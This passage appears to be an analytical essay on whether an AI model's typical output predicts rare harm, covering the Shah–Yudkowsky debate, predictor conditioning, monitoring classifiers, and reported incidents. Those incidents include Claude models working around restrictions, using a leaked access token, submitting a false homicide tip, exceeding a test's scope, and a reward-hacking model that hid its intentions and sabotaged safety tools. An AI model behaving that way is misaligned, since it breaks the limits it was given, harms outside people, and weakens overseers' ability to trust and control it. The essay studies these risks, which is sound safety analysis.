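In November 2021, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a related disagreement about whether it matters how an AI system produces its results. They were discussing a suggestion by another researcher, Richard Ngo, that developers could build systems that only state plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this was no significant improvement. He argued that a plan that could save the world in human hands would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a system whose plans were too weak to save the world would be "strategically isomorphic to a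 rock". He said that AI systems that could outdo people at alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) would also be "dangerous in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", whatever method produced it.

If Yudkowsky is right, it hardly matters that a plan comes from a bland source. A plan found by filtering a million harmless-looking drafts has the same effects as an identical plan from an agent with its own goals. The N-fold limit also applies equally to dangerous plans and very useful ones, so a user who selects hard enough to find the useful plans may also find the dangerous ones.

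Shah agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, and that such reasoning is a major source of danger. But he was more optimistic, for two reasons. First, if people carry out the plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough to mislead them, so the danger begins at a higher level of intelligence. Second, this kind of reasoning is frightening only if it aims at a bad goal, and he thought developers had a reasonable chance of avoiding that without much effort.

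Selection weakens both of Shah's reasons. A user who keeps the program with the best test score may never read it, and Yudkowsky's example was instructions for building molecular machinery that no human could check. The scorer also helps determine which goal the chosen plan serves, so a flawed scorer can select a harmful plan even if the model has no bad goal. However, Shah and Yudkowsky were discussing systems far more powerful than the small models in most of these experiments, so the results do little to settle their disagreement.

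### What a predictor infers from an unusual prompt

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes, roughly as Garfinkel's argument requires, that a model predicts text well because it has learned how the world produces text. Given a prompt, such a model infers which situations would most probably have led to that text and continues it accordingly. The paper considers any method of conditioning the model's original distribution, not just prompting, so it also covers rejection filtering.

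A user can condition only on what a text looks like. For example, they can ask for a document that claims to solve a problem, but can't require the claim to be true. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added the name of a respected research group to the title, it wrote as if it had a solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only an imitation of how such a report would sound.

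The worrying case is a condition that human authors would almost never meet. Suppose the model gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ to a document's author being a superhuman AI with bad intentions. Suppose also that one in ten of that AI's documents would pass the user's test, compared with one in a billion by humans. Among documents that pass, the odds that the author is the AI are

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{1-10^{-6}}\times\frac{0.1}{10^{-9}}\approx 100,$$

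so the model would be about 99% sure that it was imitating a malign AI. Reaching this condition by filtering would take about ten million draws. A prompt that implied the same thing would take one.

These numbers are invented, and the GPT-3.5 examples don't show that a real model reasons this way. A model also can't write better than its abilities allow, whoever it is imitating. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence probably shouldn't be trusted either. They suggest asking for the work of humans rather than AIs, labelling training texts with their date and source, and removing training data that makes the desired situation seem implausible. They also note that the model might predict a harmless cause for a surprisingly good document, such as faster progress in research.

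Carey showed that Garfinkel's reassurance gives almost no guarantee for rare prompts. Hubinger and colleagues add a reason to think that some of those prompts could get bad replies, even from a model that only predicts.

A rival explanation is that language models have mostly been benign because current neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training, not because developers trained them to predict text. The evidence is that systems trained by reinforcement learning have been benign in the same ways, which would be surprising if the prediction objective were the cause. If this explanation is right, a model that generalises much better could be dangerous even with the same objective. That would undermine the most attractive part of Garfinkel's argument, the claim that better predictors become more ordinary. Defenders can correctly reply that better predictors will still write more ordinary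 text after ordinary prompts, but selection also uses prompts that are nothing like the training data.

### A billion actions without a selector

Rare harm can matter even if nobody searches for it. If AI systems take a billion actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, we should expect a thousand harmful actions a day, even if such a low rate doesn't count as a tendency. An agent's harmful command takes effect as soon as the software runs it, whether or not anyone recognises it as harmful.

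According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. At a billion outputs a day, those limits would allow up to 100,000 cases of getting around restrictions and 2,000 of clear dishonesty. The true numbers could be much lower, and many of the cases might do no damage, but these percentages alone can't rule out thousands of incidents.

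Small error rates also add up for one person who needs every reply to be right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. They drew six replies to each question from each of 18 models and estimated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct replies out of 16. The last column in the table gives what that chance would be if every reply had the same independent chance of being wrong.

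| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but over 16 tries it is 29.4 points behind. Both models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, so when it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong on all four tries. With less reasoning, its single-try accuracy fell to 94.9% but the four-try figure stayed at 97.9%, so the extra reasoning had removed most of its occasional errors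 but none of its persistent ones.

Clustering matters for rare harm too. An average rate of one in a million could mean that every user faces the same tiny risk, or that one user in a million is in a situation where the model fails every time. Only a search over prompts is likely to find that situation.

Kelly and colleagues measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are too high to apply to everyday use. People answered 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested whether they would answer the same questions correctly 16 times in a row. The results are good evidence that models with similar single-try accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, but not that people are more reliable than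 the best models.

Developers can reduce the number of rare harms by monitoring what their agents do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. If a monitor like this caught 99% of a thousand harmful actions a day, ten would remain. But even with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it would also interrupt 100,000 out of a billion harmless actions, so the developer may have to accept a less sensitive monitor.

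### Unintended actions in ordinary work

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several kinds of action that Claude models took without being asked. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

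*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, while working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. It sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

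The argument that these results did little damage is a better defence than misuse, which doesn't apply because nobody wanted the results. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

How rare such behaviour looks depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated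 network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

With so few runs, the underlying rate in the UK test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Even 11% is millions of times higher than one in 120 million. The two figures count somewhat different things, and the large search may have missed cases, since an earlier, smaller search missed one. But the gap is probably mainly because the model had more opportunity in the UK test. Most of the 481 million transcripts contained no sign of internet access, while the UK testers had deliberately enabled it and switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards.

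Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the October cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This amounts to selection inside a single run. The agent tries something, sees whether it worked, and tries something else if it didn't. Suppose each attempt has a chance $a$ of succeeding within the rules and a chance $b$ of succeeding by breaking one. If the agent continues until something works, the share of completed tasks in which it broke a rule is

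$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.001$, this is about one task in 900. If a restriction blocks every permitted route, then $a=0$ and every success breaks a rule. An agent that makes up to 200 attempts then has an 18% chance of succeeding by breaking a rule, although $b$ has not changed. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent learns from each failure, and a well-trained agent should stop and report the problem. Still, the calculation shows how an agent can have an excellent record on ordinary tasks and a poor one on blocked tasks without any user selecting for harm. The calculation doesn't explain the false murder tip, where nothing was blocking the task.

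### Testing the three claims

The argument from typical output can be used to support three claims, and this evidence affects each of them differently. It barely weakens the claim that most replies to ordinary prompts are harmless. A search for unusual prompts provides no evidence against that claim, and neither does a handful of incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts. But "most" is a weak standard for a system that acts a billion times a day, because even a small fraction of harmful replies would be a large number.

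The claim that a model has no tendency toward harm is harder to assess, because a tendency depends on the situation. A harmful reply that appears once in a million draws, or only after a prompt that no user would send, is poor evidence of such a tendency. Harmful behavior in nine of 43 runs is much better evidence, even if the situation is uncommon. The kind of tendency also matters. Anthropic does not believe that Claude Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals, but it has observed that the model is willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task. Its study of the four break-ins also found recklessness "in the narrow pursuit of a task". So there is little evidence that these models seek harm for its own sake, but fairly strong evidence that some will break rules to finish their work.

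The third claim, that nobody can get harmful text out of the model, is false for the small open models that researchers have sampled thousands of times. It is also false for at least some commercial models if reproducing most of a copyrighted novel counts as harm. No comparable large-scale experiments exist for dangerous requests to the leading commercial models.

### Premises that fail for agents trained by reinforcement

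Garfinkel's argument assumed that training makes a model's output resemble human text. Reinforcement learning rewards results instead, so a strategy that no human would use can become common if it scores well. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the original one. They then maximise

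$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\Pr),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \Pr(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as the tilted distribution that Dorman and colleagues used to find unusual stories, and Hubinger and colleagues treat this kind of training as another way of conditioning a model. It can turn a rare behaviour into typical output. Suppose a shortcut has a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the original model and scores one point higher than any other output. With $\beta=0.05$, its weight rises by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the trained model takes the shortcut 99.8% of the time. Best-of-N would need about a million draws to find the shortcut each time the model is used, whereas training does the search only once.

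In practice, training can reinforce a shortcut only if the model tries it. A stronger penalty would also keep the shortcut rare, and with $\beta=0.1$ it would appear only about 2% of the time. Developers can also use rewards to make harmful behaviour less common. But the original model's typical output is a poor guide to what the trained model will do.

The effects may also spread beyond the shortcut. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic paper about reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task properly. An experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so. Together with the incidents of 2026, this result weakens the claim that systems trained with reinforcement learning are as benign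 as pure predictors. The evidence doesn't show whether the cause is reward training or better generalisation, since newer models have more of both.

Many agents' output can also do harm before a person reads it. Shah's first reason for optimism depended on people carrying out the plans, but an agent carries out its own plans, often one small step at a time. A person who sees only the finished result may not notice how the agent got it.

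Finally, testers have usually assumed that a model behaves the same in a test as in the real world. In the four break-ins Anthropic studied, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Claude tended to dismiss or misread the evidence that the systems were real. This is partly reassuring, because a model that believes it is in an exercise may not be willing to attack real targets. But its good behaviour in real situations then depends on recognising that they are real, and ordinary samples from easy tasks do not test that ability.
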